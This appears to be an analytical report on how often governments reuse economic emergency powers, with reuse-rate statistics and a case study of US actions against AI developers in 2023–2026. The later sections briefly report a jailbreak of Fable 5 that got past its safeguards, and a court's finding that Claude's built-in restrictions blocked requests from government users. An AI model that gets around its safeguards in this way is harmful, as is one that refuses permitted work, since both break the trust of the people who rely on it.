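| "Is informed" letters on AI chips, 2022 | Biden | Trump's administration restricted another Nvidia chip within three months |
| Section 232 tariffs on metals, 2018 | Trump | Biden added no new industries |
| International Criminal Court emergency, 2020 | Trump | Biden ended it within three months |
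| Power grid emergency, 2020 | Trump | Biden suspended the order and declared no new emergency |

In the top three rows, both parties shared the goal of maintaining or tightening export controls. In the other three, Biden had less interest in the goal or opposed it. Presidents of both parties have also used the Defense Production Act, though often for different kinds of energy. A shared goal can itself cause both an earlier use and a later one, since rivalry with China has outlasted several presidents.

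If a power is reused after the original crisis has ended, that crisis can't have caused the reuse. Reagan's 1983 emergency also meets this condition, because the hostages had come home in January 1981. But he declared it only to preserve existing export rules, and he would probably have done the same even if Carter had never used the act.

The product rule is better evidence that one use can lead to another, because Biden's administration applied it in a different crisis and against a different country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had recent experience with the rule and an existing text to adapt.

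When a different agency reuses a power, it does not inherit the first agency's staff or routines, so it must be relying on the legal precedent or following the president's wishes. If several agencies start using the power within weeks of each other, the president's wishes are the likelier explanation.

If each use made the next one easier, the gaps between uses should keep shrinking. The gaps between uses of IEEPA shrank at first but lengthened again in the late 1980s. From 1990 to 2019, the total number of IEEPA emergencies rose from 7 to 57, yet the yearly rate stayed roughly level. Early uses may have taught officials how to use the act, but later ones seem to have taught them little more.

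Individual presidents can change the rate much more. Goitein counts nine national emergencies in the first eight months of Trump's second term, almost as many as in Biden's whole term.

### What a change of president should do to a forecast

In the example of willing and reluctant presidents, a use this year implies a 43 per cent chance of another next year if the same president stays in office. The chance falls to 30 per cent under a new president whose willingness is unknown, and to 10 per cent under one who is clearly reluctant. If the first use had made the power easier for every later president to use, the chance under a new president should stay well above those two figures.

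Repeated use by one president also does little to predict use by the next. In the same example, a second consecutive year of use raises the forecast for the current president to 48 per cent but leaves the forecast for an unknown successor at 30 per cent.

For American powers, the two explanations lead to similar forecasts until January 20, 2029, when the next presidential term begins. For later dates, a forecaster should lower the rate sharply for powers that serve one party's goals, such as orders to keep coal plants open, but only slightly for export controls, which presidents of both parties have extended.

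## Estimating how soon and how often powers are reused

A forecaster needs a starting rate before adjusting for a change of president. Nobody seems to have published a dataset of first and later uses across different kinds of economic power. The closest are the Brennan Center's catalogue, which covers only national emergency powers, and an appendix by Casey and colleagues that dates every IEEPA emergency up to January 2024. The table below combines the dates from earlier sections. The rates that follow are original calculations from those dates.

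### Eighteen powers in one table

A plus sign marks a censored case. "So far" means that observation ended less than five years after the first or novel use.

| Power | Created | First or novel use | Next separate use | Gap | Reuses in 1 year | Reuses in 5 years | Widest later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, emergencies | 1977 | Nov 14, 1979 | Oct 14, 1983 | 47 months | 0 | 2 | Hackers, drug traffickers, investment abroad |
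| IEEPA, taking title to assets | 2001 | Mar 20, 2003 | none known | 23 years 8 months + | 0 | 0 | none |
| IEEPA, tariffs | 1977 | Feb 1, 2025 | Apr 2, 2025 | 60 days | 3 | 3 so far | Almost every country |
| Entity List | 1997 | Feb 3, 1997 | May 16, 1997 | 102 days | 2 or more | 2 or more | More than 3,400 entities |
| Foreign direct product rule, one company | 1959 | May 15, 2020 | Feb 24, 2022 | 21 months | 0 | 2 or more | Advanced chips bound for China |
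| Military-company list, 1998 law | 1998 | June 2020 | Aug 28, 2020 | 2 months | 1 or more | 1 or more | More companies |
| Military-company list, 2021 law | 2021 | June 2021 | Oct 2022 | 16 months | 0 | 2 or more | More companies |
| Information-technology power, product bans | 2019 | June 20, 2024 | Jan 14, 2025 | 7 months | 1 | 1 so far | Internet-connected cars |
| DPA, priority orders for civilian needs | 1950 | Jan 19, 2001 | 2013 | 12 years | 0 | 0 | Ventilators, infant formula |
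| DPA, allocation | 1950 | Apr 2020 | none by Sept 2024 | 4 years 5 months + | 0 | 0 so far | none |
| DPA, voluntary agreements | 1950 | Aug 2020 | June 11, 2026 | 5 years 10 months | 0 | 0 | Munitions |
| Section 202(c), retiring power plants | 1935 | May 23, 2025 | May 30, 2025 | 7 days | 5 | 6 so far | Backup generators |
| Section 232, after its revival | 1962 | Mar 2018 | Mar 2025 | 7 years | 0 | 0 | Cars, copper, lumber, trucks |
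| Section 122 | 1974 | Feb 20, 2026 | none | 9 months + | 0 so far | 0 so far | none |
| Section 338 | 1930 | July 20, 2026 | none known | 4 months + | 0 so far | 0 so far | none |
| German trusteeships | 2022 | June 2022 | Sept 16, 2022 | 3 months | 1 | 1 so far | A second Russian oil and gas group |
| Canada's Emergencies Act | 1988 | Feb 14, 2022 | none known | 4 years 9 months + | 0 | 0 so far | none |
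| Dutch Goods Availability Act | 1952 | Sept 30, 2025 | none known | 14 months + | 0 | 0 so far | none |

*The Prospects and Implications of Legal Challenges to President Trump’s IEEPA Tariffs* identifies four major sets of IEEPA tariffs, so three rounds followed the first.

The table omits some cases from earlier sections. It leaves out the letters on AI chips and the newer chip controls because they are further uses of export control powers that already have two rows. It leaves out Title III of the DPA and section 301 because both had earlier uses of a similar kind, which would make any starting date arbitrary, but a test below adds them back. It also leaves out uses against AI developers because the rate is meant for judging those cases and should not be calculated from them.

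The 18 powers are not a random sample. Several are here because governments use them so often, which pushes the rates up.

### The share reused within one year and within five

If governments reused *k* of *n* powers, *k* ÷ *n* is a poor estimate of the chance of reuse when *n* is small. With no reuses among nine powers, for example, it gives a chance of exactly zero, which isn't credible.

A common remedy is to start from a Jeffreys prior, a neutral assumption about the unknown share before looking at any data. In effect it adds half a reuse and half a non-reuse to the count, so the estimate becomes

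(*k* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 1).

With no reuses in nine cases, the formula gives 5 per cent. The prior is a Beta(½, ½) distribution, which the data update to Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½). The formula is the mean of this updated distribution, and the middle 95 per cent of the distribution gives an interval for the true share.

The textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), should contain the true share 95 per cent of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the actual rate is often lower and varies unpredictably. When the true share is one half, the interval contains it 95.1 per cent of the time with 17 cases but only 90.4 per cent with 18. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the Jeffreys interval or the similar Wilson interval. The intervals below come from their table of Jeffreys limits.

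For the one-year share, *n* includes only powers with at least a year of follow-up. That excludes sections 122 and 338 and leaves 16, of which governments reused six within a year:

(6 + 0.5) ÷ (16 + 1) ≈ 38 per cent, with an interval from 17 to 62 per cent.

For the five-year share, only nine powers have a long enough record. Governments reused five of them within five years:

(5 + 0.5) ÷ (9 + 1) = 55 per cent, with an interval from 25 to 83 per cent.

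Cases should be selected for the second calculation by their start date, regardless of what happened afterwards. It therefore leaves out the German trusteeships, the power plant orders, the IEEPA tariffs and the information-technology bans, even though governments have already reused all four. Adding them would raise the share to nine out of 13, but it would include recent powers only if they had been reused, while Canada's and the Netherlands' laws stayed out because their five years are not up.

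Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent. Trump's administrations were responsible for three of the six reuses within a year.

### Waiting times when some powers are still waiting

Among the 12 powers that governments reused, the median time to reuse was about a year. This figure is misleading as a forecast because it leaves out the six powers that governments have not reused, including one that has been dormant for more than 23 years.

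The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival, includes censored cases until their records end. It goes through the waits from shortest to longest. At each reuse, it multiplies the share of powers not yet reused by the fraction of waiting powers that were not reused at that point. A censored case leaves the waiting group when its record ends, without changing the share.

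| Wait | What happened | Waiting just before | Multiply by | Share not yet reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Power plant orders reused | 18 | 17/18 | 94% |
| 2 months | IEEPA tariffs and 1998 company list reused | 17 | 15/17 | 83% |
| 3 months | German trusteeships and Entity List reused | 15 | 13/15 | 72% |
| 4 months | Section 338 leaves | 13 | – | 72% |
| 7 months | Information-technology bans reused | 12 | 11/12 | 66% |
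| 9 months | Section 122 leaves | 11 | – | 66% |
| 14 months | Dutch act leaves | 10 | – | 66% |
| 16 months | 2021 company list reused | 9 | 8/9 | 59% |
| 21 months | Product rule reused | 8 | 7/8 | 51% |
| 47 months | IEEPA emergencies reused | 7 | 6/7 | 44% |
| 53–57 months | DPA allocation and Canada's act leave | 6 | – | 44% |
| 70 months | DPA voluntary agreements reused | 4 | 3/4 | 33% |
| 84 months | Section 232 reused | 3 | 2/3 | 22% |
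| 12 years | DPA priority orders reused | 2 | 1/2 | 11% |
| 23 years 8 months | IEEPA title power leaves | 1 | – | 11% |

This method gives estimates close to the simpler ones, with governments reusing 34 per cent of powers within a year and 56 per cent within five. The median wait is 47 months, when the share of powers not yet reused first drops below half. The median is a poor summary of these data because that share had already fallen to 51 per cent at 21 months, so one more early reuse would have cut the median by more than two years.

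The table also gives a forecast for a power that has already gone a year without reuse. Nine such powers were still under observation at 16 months, and governments reused two of them (22 per cent) before the end of the second year. The chance of reuse by the end of year five is 33 per cent. A first year without reuse is therefore good evidence that a power will remain unused for a while.

The method assumes that the censored powers would later have behaved like the others. That is doubtful for Canada's act because Canadian courts have ruled against its only use. The last few rows are also based on too few cases to support any forecast.

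### Turning a yearly rate into a probability

For a power in regular use, a yearly rate is more convenient. If uses occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one use in *t* years is

1 − exp(−λ*t*).

This formula fits the use of IEEPA since 1990 well. New emergencies averaged 1.8 a year from 1990 to 2023, so the predicted chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − exp(−1.8), or 83 per cent. The appendix by Casey and colleagues lists at least one in 28 of those 34 years, or 82 per cent.

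The same rate would have been useless just after IEEPA's first use. No new emergency was declared for 47 months, and at a rate of 1.8 a year, the chance of a gap that long is less than one in 1,000.

The rate has not stayed constant in recent years either. Goitein argues that Trump broke with a tradition of presidential self-restraint in 2019, when he declared the border wall emergency although unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low. The wall emergency did not rely on IEEPA, but new IEEPA emergencies also became more frequent around then. Presidents declared 1.6 a year from 1990 to 2018 and 3.0 a year from 2019 to 2023. At the earlier rate, the chance of a five-year total that high would have been only about 2 per cent.

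A constant rate fits even less well for a group of powers whose uses cluster. The 18 powers had 12 first reuses in about 69 years of combined waiting time, or about 0.175 a year. At that rate, the formula gives a 16 per cent chance of reuse within one year and 58 per cent within five. The five-year figure is close to the Kaplan-Meier estimate, but the one-year figure is less than half the corresponding estimate. This is because half of the first reuses came within seven months, while a constant rate spreads them over the whole period.

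Using the average number of reuses leads to the opposite error. The 16 powers with a year of follow-up had at least 13 reuses in that year, or about 0.8 each. The formula converts that average into a 56 per cent chance of at least one reuse, but only six of the 16 powers (38 per cent) were reused. The estimate is too high because reuse was concentrated in a few powers: three accounted for ten of the 13 reuses, while ten had none.

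### Speed and breadth

A company that resembles the first target faces a different risk from a company in another industry. The next table sorts the 12 first reuses by what the government did.

| First reuse | Powers | Waits | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a similar target | Power plant orders, 1998 and 2021 company lists, German trusteeships, Entity List | 7 days to 16 months | about 3 months |
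| On a new kind of target or for a new purpose | Product rule, IEEPA emergencies, DPA voluntary agreements, section 232, DPA priority orders | 21 months to 12 years | 5 years 10 months |
| As a general rule | IEEPA tariffs, information-technology bans | 60 days and 7 months | – |

The counting rules explain part of the contrast. The DPA is in constant military use, so only new purposes count as reuses, and these take longer to arise. Without the two DPA rows, the median for new kinds of target falls to 47 months, still more than ten times the median for similar targets.

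An emergency power can go decades before it is used for a new purpose. Congress created the military construction power in 1982, and the Cato Institute notes that presidents had used it only twice before 2019, for the Gulf War and after September 11. Its use for the border wall that year was the first for a clearly new purpose, 28 years after the power was first used.

General rules can come much sooner. Trump went from tariffs on three countries to tariffs on almost every country in 60 days. The letters on AI chips, which are not in the table, led to a general rule six weeks after Nvidia received the first. In both cases, officials already wanted the wider policy when they took the first step, and no law required a separate investigation of each new target.

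Later reuses also matter for breadth, since a power can first reach a similar target and then a new kind. The power plant orders did so within eight months, when the Energy Department extended section 202(c) to backup generators. Counting every reuse gives these shares:

| Outcome | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Any reuse | 6 of 16: 38% (17–62%) | 5 of 9: 55% (25–83%) |
| New kind of target, new purpose or general rule | 3 of 16: 21% (6–42%) | 2 of 9: 25% (5–54%) |
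| General rule | 2 of 16: 15% (3–34%) | 1 of 9: 15% (1–41%) |

The one-year and five-year columns cover different powers, so the difference between them does not measure growth over time. Both general rules in the one-year column date from 2025, which is too recent for the powers behind them to be included in the five-year column.

### Testing the estimates

The percentages below all use the Jeffreys formula.

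| Change | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6 of 16: 38% | 5 of 9: 55% |
| Drop first uses from 2025 and 2026 | 4 of 13: 32% | 5 of 9: 55% |
| Drop the three foreign laws | 5 of 13: 39% | 5 of 9: 55% |
| Add DPA Title III and section 301 | 6 of 17: 36% | 6 of 10: 59% |
| Treat the second Iran order as a reuse | 7 of 16: 44% | 5 of 9: 55% |
| Start the IEEPA tariffs from a 2019 threat | 5 of 16: 32% | 5 of 10: 50% |
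| Add four single uses from the Brennan Center catalogue | 6 of 20: 31% | 5 of 13: 39% |
| Add those four and four reused catalogue powers | 6 of 24: 26% | 6 of 17: 36% |
| Count renewals and amendments as uses | 10 of 16: 62% | 7 of 9: 75% |

The threat in the sixth row dates from May 2019, when, according to Casey and colleagues, Trump announced that he would use IEEPA to put a 5 per cent tariff on all Mexican goods but never imposed it. Counting from that threat, the next step took more than five and a half years instead of 60 days.

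People forget cases like the single uses in the seventh row. The Brennan Center records that President Harry Truman made the Public Health Service's uniformed corps a military service in June 1945, and that Clinton released emergency feed grain during a drought in July 1996. Bush invoked a power to appoint temporary military officers in December 2003, and Trump authorised the Pentagon to recall retired pilots in October 2017. The catalogue's 2024 edition lists no later use of any of these powers.

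Adding only single uses is bound to lower the rate, so the next row also adds four powers that presidents reused: farm import limits, suspensions of construction wage rules, reserve call-ups and emergency military construction. The rate falls further because only the farm import power was reused within five years. Presidents used the reserve call-up power, for example, in January 1991 and September 2001. Most of the catalogue powers concern military staffing or disaster relief, where reuse depends on another war or drought, so they are a weak guide to the reuse of sanctions or export controls.

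Only the last row gives a completely different result, because it also counts adjustments to measures already in force. Such counts are hard to compare over time. Casey and colleagues point out that Carter issued a new order for each adjustment to the Iran sanctions, while later presidents have tended to amend the original order.

The one-year estimate is the most reliable, staying between 26 and 44 per cent in every test that leaves out renewals. One in three is therefore a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a government will reuse a power within a year of using it for the first time or in a new way. The five-year estimate is less reliable, at 36 to 59 per cent, and the claim that most powers are reused within five years no longer holds when the catalogue cases are added. The finding that powers are reused faster on similar targets holds without the 2025 and 2026 cases and without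 the foreign ones, although it then rests on eight or nine powers.

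## Powers used on AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and June 2026, the US government formally used four powers on American AI developers. None of the four is among the 18 powers behind the one-in-three estimate, so they can be used to test it. Officials also threatened to use a fifth power and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release without invoking any power.

### Reports on large training runs

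President Joe Biden was the first to use one of these powers on AI developers. His executive order of October 30, 2023, relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. It set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department how they trained such models and protected them from theft, who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how the models performed in safety tests.

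Unlike Commerce's usual industry surveys, Biden's order required companies to keep reporting, including on models they had not finished building. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The requirement had lasted less than 15 months. The revocation did not change the act, so a later president could require the reports again with a new order as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

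### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute, mostly from undisputed evidence.

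Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the government. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

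He issued no order under the act, so this counts as a threatened use. An order would also have faced legal difficulties. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order under Title I if the customer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage restrictions were among those terms.

The two threats also contradicted each other. An order under the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, while a designation would treat it as a danger. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later cited the threat to use the Act as evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. Threatening to use one power can therefore weaken the legal case for using another.

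Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He announced the order on social media and cited no statute. He also warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. That warning does not count as a threatened use, because he did not say which power he meant.

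Hegseth then announced on X that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

### Two designations and two rulings

The formal designation followed on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon relied on two statutes with similar purposes but different wording, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court.

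| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law, 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from | National security systems | Contracts and subcontracts for information technology |
| Court | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld, September 25, 2026 |

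The Yale Journal on Regulation describes the 2018 power as rarely used. An American AI developer was a new kind of target for both powers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older power described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

Hegseth's announcement went much further than either statute. Section 3252 does not let the Pentagon bar a company from other agencies or stop contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work. Government lawyers accepted much of this in court. They said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for national security systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

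**The California ruling.** The government based its case on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might instead supply a sabotaged update.

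The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, that officials had denied the company a hearing beforehand, and that it did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

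Although Lin ruled for Anthropic on other points, she rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers and confirmed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had then left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as intended. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

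Lin had considered what appear to be some of the same incidents and found them minor. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

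The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. It is easier to show that "any person" might interfere with a system than that an "adversary" might. But the wording cannot explain why the courts differed over free speech, because the same constitutional rule applies to both designations. Lin thought the government had punished criticism, while the appeals court saw an ordinary failure to agree on a contract.

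The appeals court's view would make the 2018 power easier to reuse, because other suppliers also refuse contract terms. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

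In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But in California, Lin had blocked the other designation within weeks. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

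### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans, whose access the export order did not restrict.

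Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which it had sent to chip makers for years. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) notes that this was also the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, which makes it a novel use. The letter came three years and nine months after the first known letters on AI chips.

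### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version. He said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his account, the company refused and the government used export controls as a last resort.

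Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. On June 12 it said that the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on June 30, added that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had since tested eight other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

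The test results support Anthropic's claim that this jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but the results come from the company itself. They do not show whether a more serious jailbreak was possible, and Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. They also do not show whether the company refused a request to act before the order. Anthropic does not mention such a request in either of its statements.

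### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it cited two legal provisions:

- a rule on exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter covered foreign nationals of every country
- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology that is essential to national security.

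Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign national the model weights would probably count as a release. But ordinary users send a prompt and receive an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said in the past that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

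The government could reply that a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on many of the original's answers, a technique called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreign national in the United States as an export.

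Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that some answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

The legal basis therefore looks weakest for the part of the order that affected the most people. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

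### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic did not challenge the export order in court. It trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

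The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic promised the government expanded access to its most capable models before release, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. These security commitments are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while its newest product was offline, and they may outlast the order by years.

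Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Some observers suspected that the order continued the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth celebrated it, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But a different department issued the order, the government had been working with Anthropic on an earlier Mythos model since April, and the restrictions ended in less than three weeks. Two weeks after the order, the government also intervened in the release of an OpenAI model, although with a request rather than an order. Hostility to Anthropic therefore does not fully explain the order.

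It is not publicly known whether Commerce sent a second such letter to an AI developer between July and early December 2026. The letters are confidential, and the June order became public because Anthropic announced it. A developer that could comply without taking a product offline might never disclose that it had received a letter.

The letters about chips soon led to general rules. But policy on AI models has so far moved away from general rules, with the November 2026 chip rule repealing a planned control on model weights.

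### Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set out a voluntary approach. It directed officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

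The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce's letter to Anthropic therefore did not violate the order, even if it was hard to reconcile with the order's voluntary approach.

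The new policy soon affected OpenAI. On June 26 the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news" because the company had planned a public launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.

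Because OpenAI complied voluntarily and no official is known to have publicly threatened it with a particular power, this counts as neither a use nor a threatened use. However, OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's models offline.

The administration reportedly finished the review framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who can see it. In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the export order, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together amount to licensing. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the conditions and allow court review.

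"Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on developers but not their legal position, because a company that ignores the framework breaks no known law. The company does risk receiving a letter that takes effect within hours and rests on a legal theory that no court is known to have tested. Cooperation does not fully protect a company either, since Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

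The Congressional Research Service also points out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. After the June order, refusal seems less likely from the largest American companies than from smaller or foreign ones.

### Reported talks about Nvidia

The Defense Production Act came up again in November 2026, over who should run Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, and the board reinstated him later that month. *The Washington Post*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the threat of the act to pressure the board into bringing him back. One unnamed official said the law could force Nvidia to move more of its production to military projects, which would reduce its profits.

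A Pentagon official told *Newsweek* that the Defense Production Act discussions "never happened", according to ChinaTechNews' *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (2026). Trump did say that he had personally "convinced" the board to reinstate Huang, which shows that the administration was interested in the outcome. Both the account of the discussions and the denial come from anonymous sources.

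Even if the talks took place, they would not count as a threatened use, because no official publicly threatened the company. They would still be revealing, since choosing a company's chief executive has nothing to do with supplying the armed forces.

### The record by power

The dates run to December 5, 2026. "Next use" means the next formal use of the same power on an AI developer.

| Power | Date | Type of use | Next use |
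|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title VII, reports on AI training | October 30, 2023 | Formal, novel; revoked January 20, 2025 | None known |
| DPA, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude | February 24, 2026 | Threat | No order known; reported talks about Nvidia in November 2026, which the Pentagon denies |
| Section 3252 designation of Anthropic | March 3, 2026 | Formal, novel; struck down August 27, 2026 | None known |
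| Section 4713 exclusion of Anthropic | March 2026 | Formal, novel; upheld September 25, 2026, rehearing requested | None known |
| Export control letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12, 2026 | Formal, novel; lifted June 30, 2026 | Not established, because letters can remain secret |
| No power invoked: limited release of GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026 | Voluntary compliance with a request | Not applicable |
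| No power invoked: review framework under Executive Order 14409 | Reportedly finished in August 2026 | Voluntary, unpublished | Not applicable |

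## What the record implies for intervention in frontier AI

By early December 2026, none of the four powers that the US government had used on American AI developers had a known second use on one. There is still a plausible argument for expecting more intervention:

1. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was a novel use of a power.
2. Governments often reuse comparable powers after a novel use.
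3. Frontier AI resembles the cases in which they did.
4. No obstacle is strong enough to break the pattern.
5. The government will therefore probably intervene more in frontier AI.

The premises support only the weaker conclusion that the government will probably influence more model releases, but that each particular kind of formal order has less than a 50% chance of being issued before the end of 2027.

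### How well the June order fits earlier cases

The June letter used an established power in a new way, to restrict access to an AI model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that export control laws were never designed for this. If so, the order was also legally weak.

It is more of a stretch to say that governments often reuse such powers. They reused about one in three within a year, and half of the first reuses came within seven months. The June order is already almost six months old. For a power that has gone six months without reuse, the waiting-time table gives a chance of reuse by the end of 2027 of

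1 − (11/12 × 8/9) ≈ 19 per cent.

The power may have been used through secret letters, but a forecast that anyone can check has to leave them out.

Powers to intervene in frontier AI would have many similar targets, one important feature they share with the powers that were quickly reused. Several American companies now build frontier models, and each new release is a possible target.

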